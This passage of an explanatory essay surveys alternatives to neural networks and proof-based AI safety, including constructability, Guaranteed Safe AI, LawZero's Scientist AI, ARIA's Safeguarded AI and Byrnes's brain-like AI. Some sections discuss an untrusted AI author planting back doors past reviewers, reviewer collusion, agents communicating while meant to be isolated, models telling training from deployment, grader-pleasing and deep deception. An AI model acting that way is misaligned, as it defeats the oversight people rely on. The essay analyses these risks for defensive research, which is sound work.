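Segerie and Gédéon also asked Claude to build a diagram of how visual concepts combine and to revise it after each training image. Parts of the diagram were sensible. For instance, a construction company's details and safety warnings made up "signs posted", which suggested a temporary fence. However, the diagram grew in proportion to the number of images. ImageNet's main training set has about 1.28 million photographs, so even one new entry for each would produce more than a million entries. A diagram that captured general concepts would grow more slowly over time, because most new photographs would contain no new concepts. Segerie and Gédéon suggest that Claude could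 tidy the diagram periodically, but they haven't shown that this would work.

### World models and policies as code

Language models have done much better at writing code for tasks with clear rules and quick feedback. A policy is the part of a system that chooses its actions, and Google has used one that an AI wrote to run its data centres. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, in which Gemini models propose changes to a program and an automatic evaluator keeps the changes that score best. One of its programs decides which machine should take each computing job. If a job would use a share *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a share *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is

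−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and the highest score wins. A machine on which the job would take half of each scores −3. One on which it would take 20 per cent of the processor and 80 per cent of the memory scores −5.25. The rule avoids lopsided fits, which leave machines with spare processors but no memory to go with them. According to Google, it recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity worldwide. Google also valued the fact that engineers could read and debug it.

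Other experiments have produced whole world models. In October 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and some sample play. Gemini wrote a world model as a Python program that listed the legal moves, updated the position and decided who had won. The researchers tested the program against the sample play and gave Gemini the errors to fix. A conventional search program then used the finished world model to plan. In nine of ten games, this combination played at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it chose moves itself. The researchers had invented four of the games, so Gemini could not have memorised them.

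In another DeepMind experiment in 2026, the language model took no part in play. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote complete policies for 16 one-player text games, and the code earned a higher average reward than Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.2 did by playing directly. This is constructability on a small scale, since a network wrote a program that then worked alone. Zeng and colleagues also used models that wrote the rules as code to get a near-perfect score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but those models stayed involved during play.

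All of these tasks can be scored exactly, and a failed attempt has almost no consequences, but tests can still miss rare rules. If a rule matters once in 10,000 moves, a sample of 500 moves has about a 95 per cent chance of never involving it. Someone who knows the game could notice the missing rule by reading the code, which is an advantage over a network, but only if someone reads it. The game experiments measured how well the programs played, not how well people understood them.

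### Learning a readable model of the world

Nobody can give a language model the rules of biology or the economy, but Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI safety researcher, wants to extract such rules from data. *Research Agenda* (2025) describes a "standalone" world model, one that isn't part of an agent with goals. People would study it to learn, for example, how to interpret neural networks or enhance human intelligence. Ruthenis hopes that reading it would be like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook together, which is hard but something people know how to do.

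The method is compression. Suppose a file holds readings from 1,000 thermometers, 100 in each of ten cities. At 10 bits a reading, it takes 10,000 bits. If the readings within each city are nearly the same, a shorter file could store one temperature for each city (100 bits), a small correction for each thermometer (2,000 bits) and a program that combines them (say 200 bits), or 2,300 bits in total. The shorter file contains a variable for each city's temperature, although nobody gave the compressor information about cities. Ruthenis expects a powerful enough compressor to find the world's other useful concepts in the same way. To keep the result readable, the compressor would measure length in a language people understand, such as Python.

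Ruthenis argues that this rule would keep neural networks out, because a network written in Python has to list every weight, which adds to the length. With enough data, though, a network can save more length than its weights add. A billion 16-bit weights add 16 billion bits, but if they save a hundredth of a bit per word on 15 trillion words of text, they save 150 billion bits. The rule therefore excludes networks only if a shorter symbolic description exists and the compressor finds it. Ruthenis believes that one exists because people understand the world in "locally simple" steps, such as from cells to tissues to organs. This is plausible for biology textbooks, but much less clear for everything a language model has learned about tone of voice or the look of a street.

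The failures of symbolic AI don't directly refute the plan, since only the plan's output has to be symbolic. The process that finds that output could use neural networks or any other method. But nobody has designed this process yet. Ruthenis divides the work of designing it into three problems.

The most advanced of these is learning an abstraction from the details that share it, as with the city temperatures. Details can also share information in less obvious ways. If two switches control one staircase lamp, the position of one switch gives no information about whether the lamp is on, but the positions of both determine it. A good method has to separate information repeated across several variables, information found in only one, and information available only from a combination of them. Ruthenis considers the theory well developed.

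Another problem is recognising an abstraction when it moves. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, a pattern called a glider drifts across the grid. A program that defined the glider by its original cells would lose track of it after a few steps, when it occupies entirely different cells. Ruthenis has a conceptual account of how to follow such objects but no precise formulation.

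The remaining problem is choosing which data to learn from. The first two methods depend on each other, because a program can't learn what a glider is until it can follow one, and can't follow one until it has learned what to look for. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* (2025) is about how to learn both together, but Ruthenis calls it "little more than a stub".

Ruthenis's optimistic estimate for the whole project was three to five years, or less if AI could do the mathematics. Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the mathematics may no longer be the main obstacle. But a theorem prover needs an exact statement to prove, and most of this agenda doesn't have one yet.

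Several readers objected. One thought a good world model needs an agent with a goal, because there are endless facts about, say, wrinkles in shirts, and only a goal can determine which are worth learning. Ruthenis replied that people could supply the goal by choosing the data and asking the questions. Another reader said the plan needs a revolution in program synthesis. Researchers in that field have worked on layered, reusable concepts for decades, and the reader asked what Ruthenis would do differently. Ruthenis offered to answer privately, partly for safety reasons, so the public case for the plan is still incomplete.

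A third reader suggested first spending up to six months on the intended application, since someone who wants to enhance intelligence will have to learn the peculiarities of genetics anyway. Ruthenis answered with a version of Sutton's bitter lesson, but the general methods that have succeeded recently have mostly been neural networks.

### Small pieces of cognition inside ordinary code

The AI safety company Conjecture had a less ambitious plan, which keeps neural networks but limits each one to a small task. Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, define cognitive software as the kind of instructions that a person could write on a sheet of paper for an intern but can't yet express in ordinary code. A program to handle complaints might use ordinary code to fetch the order, check the refund limit and send the payment. It would call a language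 model only to decide whether the complaint describes a broken product. Engineers could test that judgement separately, and the model would not handle payments.

Leahy and Alfour planned five phases. The first two were a platform for running such programs and a new programming language for writing them. The third was a way to combine many small pieces without losing track of the whole. In the fourth, engineers would teach a model selected facts and check what it concluded from each. Ideally, the model would start out knowing patterns of language but no facts, but Conjecture couldn't afford to train one like that. The fifth was "cognitive emulation", or systems that reason in steps people would recognise as their own.

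Conjecture released early versions of the platform and the language, and called the language a proof of concept. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the company was closing and joined ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. A funder would therefore have to find another team for the later, more speculative phases. The closure doesn't show that the approach was wrong, since companies close for many reasons.

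### Reading 100 million lines

Segerie and Gédéon estimate how long a program produced by one of these plans would be if it could replace a large neural network. They imagine someone who learns a new concept every minute for 20 years, which comes to about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, the program would have 100 million lines, which they say is also the length of Apple's macOS. The number of concepts may be too high, since the person never sleeps, but ten lines seems very few for a concept like "fragile".

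The table shows how long one reading would take a reviewer who works 1,800 hours a year and carefully reviews 200 lines an hour. The hourly rate is an assumption, and a reviewer looking for deliberate sabotage would probably be slower.

| Program | Lines read per hour | Hours | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million lines | 200 | 500,000 | 280 |
| 100 million lines | 50 | 2 million | 1,100 |
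| 2 billion lines, roughly Google's codebase in 2015 | 200 | 10 million | 5,600 |

At $250,000 a year for each reviewer, the first figure, 280 person-years, would cost $70 million, which an AI company could easily pay. Cyc took about seven times as much labour.

But one reading wouldn't be enough. If a tenth of the program changed every month, reading the new code would take 50,000 hours a month, or about 330 full-time reviewers for as long as development continued. Reviewers would also have to understand how the parts interact. A program of 100 million lines might have 100,000 modules of 1,000 lines, which form about five billion pairs. At an hour a pair, checking them all would take 2.8 million person-years. If each module could exchange data with only ten others, there would be 500,000 pairs, and checking them would take no longer than reading the code did. So strictly limiting the connections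 between modules would shorten the audit more than reading faster would.

Tests can replace some of the reading. Segerie and Gédéon admire SQLite, a widely used database program with 590 lines of tests for every line of code. At that ratio, 100 million lines of code would need 59 billion lines of tests. Only AI could write so many, and people would have to decide how much to trust them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) provides some evidence on what happens when AI speeds up the writing of code but people still review it. The study followed 802 developers at a firm that had told them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is encouraging about ordinary mistakes, but a firm reverses a change only after someone notices a problem, so the reversal rate would not include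 flaws that stayed hidden.

### An author nobody trusts

Hidden flaws matter more here than in ordinary software, because the code is written by a neural network, the kind of system that people want to replace. Segerie and Gédéon accept that nobody can guarantee the safety of a powerful coding model, so they would confine it. They also want an international agreement to keep all powerful AIs inside laboratories, but concede that this arrangement looks unstable.

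Open-source software has already had an author of this sort. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements to XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux. Over about two years this person earned the authority to publish new releases, then in early 2024 added a back door. Much of the harmful code was inside files that looked like test data, and a step needed to activate it was in the published packages but not in the public version history. An engineer discovered the back door by chance after noticing that logins took half a second too long. The project had readable code, a version history and tests, the same protections that constructability relies on.

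AI reviewers could read every line much faster than people and pass on only the suspicious parts. With 500,000 pull requests of 200 lines each, flagging the worst 2 per cent would leave people 10,000 hours of reading, or less than six person-years. If this process catches 95 per cent of deliberate back doors, an author that plants five has a 23 per cent chance of getting at least one through, but reviewers will almost certainly catch at least one. The response to a discovery therefore matters as much as the detection rate. If the first discovery ends the project, the author's best strategy is to plant one back door, which has a 5 per cent chance of success. If reviewers only delete what they find, the author can keep trying until something gets through.

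These figures also hold only if the reviewers are honest. A copy of the author might share its blind spots or its aims, so the reviewer should probably be a different model, perhaps an older one, which people have more reason to trust but which also misses more. Keeping the author and reviewer from communicating may be hard too, since the OpenAI agents found a way to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated.

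Segerie and Gédéon set aside the hardest case, "deep deception", as a working hypothesis. The term usually describes a system whose parts look innocent individually but deceive people when they work together. They think the concern is probably overestimated, and say the only way they know to prevent it in a general superhuman system is formal proof inside giant simulations. They rate their argument for safety as weaker than their argument for feasibility, and don't think the plan should be the world's top priority. Their caution seems right, because reading modules one at a time is the method most likely to miss this kind of deception.

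### Signs that a project is failing

A funder can judge one of these projects before the system is finished. The length of the code is the easiest thing to track. Stockfish's code stayed about the same length for ten years while the engine became far stronger. Suppose instead that every one-third cut in the flower recogniser's errors doubled the length of its program. Going from 24 errors per 100 photographs to 1 would then make the program for just one kind of flower about 230 times as long.

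Modules can also become unreadable as a whole while each line stays clear. Leahy and Alfour noticed this in Voyager's library, which began with sensible functions such as "mineCoalOre" and later added "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A good programmer would have written one function that takes the number of ores as an argument. To measure the problem, a funder could regularly ask engineers who are new to the project to make a small, specified change, and record how long they take and what else they break. It is also a bad sign if reviewers start approving edits because the tests pass, even though they can't explain the code.

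The sign most likely to be missed is the gradual return of neural networks. Counting lines of code won't reveal it, because a program could have 50 million lines of plain code and still rely on one large network for every important decision. A better check is to remove each network in turn and see which tasks the system can still do. Developers will be strongly tempted to add networks, as Stockfish's were. Adding them could have raised the flower recogniser's accuracy from 76 to 92 per cent. Before the work starts, a funder could set a maximum size for each network, require each to have one job that people can test separately, and treat any request to raise the limit as a failed milestone.

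## Using proofs in place of trust in a network

Reviewers can read every line of a program and still miss a back door, and tests only cover the cases that somebody thought to try. A mathematical proof covers every case that its assumptions allow. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of powerful AI should have to supply guarantees of this kind, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants already must. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts:

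- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what people are unsure about.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI itself can be a neural network that nobody understands. The non-neural parts only have to check the network's work, so the performance penalty of earlier alternatives may matter much less.

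### A proof about a water tank

Suppose a water company wants the level in a tank to stay between 10 and 90 cm. Once a minute, a controller measures the level and, if it is below 50 cm, runs a pump for the next minute. The pump adds 8 cm a minute, and customers draw off between 2 and 5 cm a minute.

The world model is a single equation:

next level = *h* + *u* − *d*,

where *h* is the current level, *u* is 8 if the pump runs and 0 if it doesn't, and *d* can be any number from 2 to 5. The specification is that the level is between 10 and 90 at every measurement. To prove it, suppose that the level is within those limits now. There are two cases:

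- If *h* is below 50, the pump runs and the level rises by 3 to 6 cm. The next level is at least 13 and less than 56.
- If *h* is 50 or more, the pump is off and the level falls by 2 to 5 cm. The next level is at least 45 and at most 88.

The level is therefore still within the limits a minute later, and the same argument applies to every later minute. This short proof covers every permitted starting level and every pattern of demand within the range, which no amount of testing could do.

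The proof also assumes that the pump works and the sensor is accurate. Engineers can relax some of these assumptions. If the sensor may be wrong by up to 3 cm, the pump might run at a true level of almost 53 or stay off at 47, and the same two cases still prove that the level stays within the limits. But if the sensor sticks at 40, the pump never stops, and a tank that starts at 50 will pass 90 within 14 minutes. A burst pipe that drains 12 cm a minute would empty the tank even with the pump running. The specification covers only the water level, so the proof would also hold if the water were contaminated.

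Dalrymple and colleagues show how doubts about the world model weaken a guarantee. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most *ε* per step, a proof covering *n* steps gives a real-world probability of safety of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If that chance is one in 100,000 per minute, the tank's guarantee is 98.6 per cent for a day but only about half a per cent for a year. The tank may well stay safe all year, but the proof gives little reason to expect it. One remedy is to approve a system for a short period and then verify it again. Another is to monitor it while it runs. If the tank's level drops by 10 cm in a minute, demand must be outside the modelled range or something has broken, and a backup system should take over.

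A safety specification also differs from the objectives that caused trouble for Eurisko and AIXI. A level of 50 cm meets the specification no better than 60 cm does, so the controller gains nothing by going to extremes. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, to relieve the pressure toward extremes. The company can still ask the controller to save electricity within the specified limits.

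### Proving things about networks, outputs and programs

Suppose the company replaces the simple rule with a neural network that has learned when electricity is cheap. The company could try to prove that the network always keeps the tank safe. In many networks, each neuron is inactive and outputs zero when its total input is negative, and is active and passes the total on when it is positive. A network of 512 such neurons could have up to 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, combinations of active and inactive neurons. A verifier avoids checking most of them by calculating the range of values that each neuron can produce, which often shows that a neuron can't switch between active and inactive.

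But these ranges can be too wide. If two neurons always have equal outputs between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. A verifier that treats the neurons separately can only establish that the result is between −1 and 1. It then has to divide the inputs into smaller ranges and try again, and the number of ranges can grow very quickly.

The size of network that people can verify depends on the tool and the property. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) found that networks of 64 to 512 neurons are about the limit for general software verifiers, which analyse the network's code. Specialised tools can handle much larger networks, including some image networks with millions of weights, where they usually prove that no tiny change to one particular photograph would change its label. In *The 7th International Verification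 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe an annual contest that compares these tools for scale and speed. By comparison, the language model that Frieder used on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles has 176 billion weights.

Language models also accept too many inputs to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier which can only query the model may have to try them all. Verification becomes feasible only if the permitted inputs follow a pattern with a compact mathematical description, such as a simple grammar. As an example of current progress, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a verified result for one behaviour, closing quotation marks, at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The result applies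 to a specially constructed version of the model, not to the original model's own mechanism.

It is much easier to check each output. The company can let its network propose any amount of pumping *u*, and allow the proposal only if

*h* + *u* − 2 ≤ 90 and *h* + *u* − 5 ≥ 10.

At a level of 85, a proposal to add 8 cm fails the check, because low demand would take the level to 91. The system then uses the original rule, which leaves the pump off. Every permitted action keeps the level within the limits, where the original rule is known to be safe, so the combined system is safe whatever the network proposes. The check is two lines long and would work equally well for a network with a trillion weights. The proof service EUREKA relies on the same kind of check.

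The company could also replace the network with a program and prove that the program has certain properties. The best-known example of a verified program is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C code. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, systems built on verified components such as seL4, including one on a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers. But the original proof took about 20 person-years. Segerie and Gédéon estimate that a readable replacement for a large network would be 100 million lines long. At the same rate, verifying it would take about 230,000 person-years.

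Checking outputs is therefore the most promising use of proofs with today's networks, provided that someone can write a good enough world model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a world model may be much simpler than the system it checks. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well is long and complicated. If the same is true in other domains, people would need to be able to read only the world model.

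### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

The main objection to Guaranteed Safe AI is that the real world is much harder to describe than a tank or a chessboard. A proof that an AI's business plan will harm nobody would need a model of customers, competitors and governments, and any important omission would make the proof worthless. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people probably can't write accurate models of the economy or a sensitive ecosystem by hand. They suggest that language models could write these models as probabilistic programs, which experts would audit.

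They also think that a model of human behaviour that was both readable and highly accurate would itself amount to a general AI. So the model can list everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the proof has to cover every possibility. The tank's model treats demand this way. But if demand could be anything from 0 to 20 cm a minute, no controller could meet the specification, because the pump adds only 8. Similarly, a model that allowed for everything people might do in response to a business plan could rule out nearly every useful plan.

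Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI can cause a catastrophe only if it can make complicated plans that work, and that this requires the world to be predictable enough to model. This is a good point, but it doesn't show that anyone could read the model or use it in a proof, since the AI's predictions might be buried in billions of weights. A verifier's model also has to cover every plan the AI might try, while an attacker needs only one that works.

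Their most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators could examine the tank model's assumption that demand never exceeds 5 cm a minute, whereas assumptions hidden in a network's training data are much harder to find. So the objection gives no reason to prefer methods without a model. But *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that a formal definition of safety may be too narrow to exclude some catastrophes, and that provably safe systems may perform too poorly for anyone to use them.

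Proofs are most convincing in surroundings that engineers have built. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. A synthesiser can reliably reject every sequence on a list, but nobody can work out from physics alone which sequences belong on it.

### AI-written proofs and the problem of specifications

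Proofs used to take the most effort in this work, but AI has quickly reduced that effort. In April 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, then a leading system, proved 49 of the 658 university competition problems it attempted in PutnamBench. In 2026, EUREKA proved nearly all of them. AI also helps decide what to prove. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 conjectured a new formula in particle physics and another OpenAI model proved it.

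A competition problem comes with an exact statement already written, but most of what people want from AI does not. The faulty sorting program that GenProg "repaired" shows why this matters. Its tests checked only that the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. A proof that the output was in order would not have helped, because an empty list is always in order. The specification also has to say that the output contains exactly the same items as the input.

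In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple says that proofs are much harder for an AI to game than tests, because a proof has to hold for every case. That is true if the specification is right. If it is wrong, a better prover will also be better at finding programs that meet the specification but defeat its purpose.

Specifying "harm" is harder still. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives an example specification that limits the probability that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. An AI doctor that never treats anyone would meet this specification. Requiring it to treat patients would mean defining adequate treatment, which takes a great deal of medical knowledge.

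Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every situation. The tank's specification is at level 3, which covers limited properties that are fairly easy to state. They also rank verifiers from 0 to 10, and the tank's proof is at the top because people can read and check it. Recent progress has mostly been in verifiers.

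AI can help with specifications too, for instance by looking for cases where two proposed specifications disagree. If a sorting program is given the list 3, 1 and returns an empty list, the output satisfies "in order" but fails "in order, with the same items". Most people could say whether that output is correct without knowing formal logic. But they still have to recognise the mistake, and they can't judge a case that nobody shows them.

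### A predictor without goals

Scientist AI tries to avoid writing a formal definition of harm. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, founded the non-profit LawZero to build the system. LawZero launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The system's central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. People could therefore ask in plain words how likely an action is to hurt someone. Because the Predictor is still a neural network, Scientist AI is a hedge against today's training methods but not against neural networks themselves.

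Two changes to training are meant to keep the Predictor from developing goals, and the first is to the data. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that only direct measurements, the results of running code and proven mathematics enter the dataset as facts. Everything else is recorded as who said what. If an author wrote that temperatures will rise by 1.5°C, the Predictor learns that the author wrote this and must separately estimate whether it is true. It should then learn to explain what people say, including their lies and ambitions, without imitating them.

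The second change, called consequence-invariance, is that training never rewards a prediction for what happens after it is released. LawZero illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game to be proved right. The Predictor has no such incentive, because training scores it only on a fixed dataset that its answers can't change.

Before releasing an answer, the system also uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would increase the risk of harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would and a 30 per cent chance that giving this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it.

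In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. A dangerous one is likely to cause serious harm despite these checks. Under the paper's conditions,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Suppose all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, and each is weighted by how likely it is before training begins. *R* is the largest weighted share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training could multiply this share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If *C* is 100 million, the limit is one in ten, which is too high to be reassuring.

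Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan has to pass 20 safety checks, each with an independent one per cent chance of wrongly approving it. The chance of passing all 20 is 10⁻⁴⁰. But if one false belief, say that a certain chemical is harmless, could cause all 20 errors, the chance is closer to one in 100. The theorem doesn't establish whether the data contain enough information to recognise every hazard, so it protects against hidden goals much more than against hazards the data don't reveal.

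They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training directly rewards dangerous behaviour, which is a sensible reason but not a measurement. LawZero, in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions and says the paper proposes experiments to test them. The researchers haven't ruled out that the network has goals that it can't or doesn't put into words, though they argue that acting on such goals would require the same rare pattern of errors.

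The paper lists requirements for sorting the data into facts and claims but doesn't give a finished method. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the Predictor. The omission about agents matters because the Predictor's first job will be to watch other companies' agents and block harmful actions. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, so nobody yet knows how well they will perform. Today's best agents learned many of their skills through rewards for outcomes, but the Predictor must be trained without such rewards.

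In another experiment, LawZero researchers disturbed the internal activity of open language models while the models processed one sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models, which had 8 to 32 billion weights, often answered perfectly. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to tell whether it is in training. A network that behaves well only in training would be a problem for any safety method that relies on observations made during training.

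### ARIA's change of course

The most substantial attempt to put Guaranteed Safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple, its first director, set out the original plan in 2024. Leading AI models would help experts to write world models and specifications, search for proofs, and train systems that could pass the checks. The result would be a "gatekeeper" that let an AI act only within agreed limits. The programme's three strands would cover the mathematical tools, the machine learning, and the application of both to problems such as balancing an electricity grid.

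Dalrymple also hoped to change international politics. Countries might race to build unrestricted AI if the safe route looked slow and unprofitable. In his simple game-theory model, they would have good reason to cooperate if AI with guarantees made superhuman agents safe to release in less than 15 years and, until then, delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI.

ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work, and paid several teams to prepare full proposals. In November 2025 it cancelled the award before choosing a winner. Dalrymple told ARIA that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that AI companies would soon produce many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that the programme would more likely than not have rejected every proposal. When he mentioned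 this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA moved the money to the mathematical tools.

ARIA then dropped its planned funding call for applications such as electricity grids. The programme had assumed that companies might not make the riskiest AI openly available, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says events have proved this wrong. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded him as director.

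Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Connections in these systems that once had their own wires now run over the internet. By December 2026, the funding page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invited teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. They would work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team would attack each finished system.

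This is a much less ambitious use of proofs. The 2024 plan would have put powerful AI behind a gatekeeper, while the new one strengthens the systems that somebody else's AI might attack. A verified firewall works even if no other country or company agrees to anything. But it does nothing to prevent misalignment and can't stop an AI from persuading an employee to let it in.

The revised plan still depends on neural networks to write the proofs. Ammann expects that as networks write more proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully. She also lists as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A misaligned model couldn't get a false proof past a sound checker, but it could help write a specification that omits a weakness it later exploits.

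## How a successful alternative could increase the danger

Most of the objections so far have been that non-neural AI might fail, either because it would be no easier to understand or because it couldn't match neural networks. But the research could also make the world more dangerous by succeeding. This could happen in four ways:

- Developers adopt the new method because it is more capable, but leave out its safeguards.
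- The method needs so little computing power that limits based on chips stop working.
- It goes from unimpressive to extremely powerful before anyone has time to test it properly.
- Its ideas make neural networks more capable too.

### Byrnes's brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes gives the fullest account of how a cheap new method could arrive suddenly, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) and *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). "Foom" is slang for a very fast rise to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in essentially every field. Byrnes expects this to come from "brain-like" AI, which would use the same learning techniques as the human brain without copying any particular brain. Such AI would still be machine learning and not a non-neural alternative, but much of the argument applies to any powerful new learning method. Byrnes expects that shortly before superintelligence, the method behind it will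 be as obscure as probabilistic programming is now.

The main evidence that such a method exists is the brain. One basic design, simple enough to fit in the human genome, let people learn to farm, do science and build rockets. Byrnes guessed that people would find an artificial version in 5 to 25 years, and that language models would never reach that level of ability. Byrnes estimated that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance disagree with the second prediction, and it looks weaker after language models' progress in 2026. A better method could still exist, and stronger language models might help people find it.

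Byrnes thinks brain-like AI would be much harder to make safe than language models, because language models get most of their abilities by imitating people. In his made-up example, learning from human text raises an untrained model's chance of writing a certain difficult proof from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 0.1 per cent, a factor of 10⁴⁷. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 30 per cent, a factor of 300. Through imitation, the models also pick up human habits, including decent ones. A brain-like AI would learn what people do without any built-in tendency to do the same. Its goals would come from its rewards, and Byrnes expects it to treat people as things to manipulate unless someone designs a reward that makes it care about them.

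That reward would be ordinary code. Byrnes guesses that the human brain's equivalent for compassion and following norms would take dozens to hundreds of lines of readable Python, but nobody knows how to write them, so being able to read the goal would not make the system safe. The system would also keep learning while people used it, so safety tests would go out of date. A weaker AI couldn't check even a small sample of the system's decisions if each one depended on six months of experience that the weaker AI lacked.

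A non-neural system that learned without imitating people would also lack imitation as a source of decent behaviour. But this difference from language models is shrinking, because they now get more reinforcement learning. Byrnes also worries about this trend, and Højmark and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made versions of o3 much more responsive to what they believed the grader wanted.

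### Adoption without the safeguards

Developers are most likely to remove a safeguard if it reduces performance and the system works without it. A laboratory might publish a program that learns by writing new code but waits for a person to approve each addition. If the program learns ten times faster without the approvals, a company racing its competitors will be tempted to remove them. Stockfish's developers gave up their readable formula for about 92 rating points, even though they were competing only at chess. The risk is lower when the method depends on the safeguard. For example, a program that searches for proofs is much less useful without something to check them.

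Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, expects AI companies to try proposals they already have if language models stop improving. He thinks the successful one would probably still use neural networks, but published non-neural methods would also be available. To estimate the timing, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something *n* years old has an even chance of lasting another *n* years. The design behind language models is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally important advance within three years. The estimate is crude because it uses only the design's age.

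Byrnes warns that almost everyone he can think of who is trying to replace language models with something more powerful describes the work in terms that suggest safety, such as "controllability", "robustness" or even "interpretability". He thinks these researchers are sincere but mistaken, and that campaigns against language models may help them, because they can truthfully say that they dislike language models too. This is his impression of a small field rather than a survey, but it is a good reason for funders not to choose projects by how they are described.

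### Escaping limits on computing power

One proposed way to restrain AI is to limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ operations, and a neural network would need 10²⁶ to gain a dangerous ability. A new method that is 1,000 times more efficient would need only 10²³, which is within the limit. The table assumes that a data-centre chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent.

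| | Neural network | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 10²⁶ | 10²³ |
| Compared with the limit | 100 times too many | One-tenth of the limit |
| Chips needed to finish in 100 days | 29,000 | 29 |
| Rental cost | $139 million | $139,000 |

The limit would forbid training the network, which only large companies and governments could afford, but would allow the new method, which even a small start-up, a university department or a criminal group could afford. A large company that used its full allowance of 10²⁴ operations would also get results that would take 10²⁷ with a neural network. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls these the access effect, where more people can reach a given ability, and the performance effect, where the same computing power achieves more. Whoever has the most computing power still reaches a given ability first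 and goes further.

Regulators could lower the limit to below 10²³ operations, but then they would have to find and monitor groups of fewer than 30 chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that limits on computing power would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough, and rates the discovery of a much more efficient method as almost impossible to reverse. Byrnes guesses that brain-like AI would need 1,000 times less computing power than language models did in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth of that would be 2 × 10²², or 58 days on ten of the chips in the example. He expects tens of thousands of groups could do it. He also suggests that one gaming card might be enough, but at 10¹⁴ useful operations a second it would take more than six years, so training on one card within months would require an even more efficient method.

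Neural networks are also becoming more efficient, by 3 to 60 times a year according to the estimates Barnett cites. At those rates, the hundredfold gap between the limit and the dangerous network would close in about four years at the slowest and just over one at the fastest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that developers can also stay under a limit by training a small model on a larger one's answers. Such a limit could therefore fail without a new method, but a new method could leave regulators no time to adjust.

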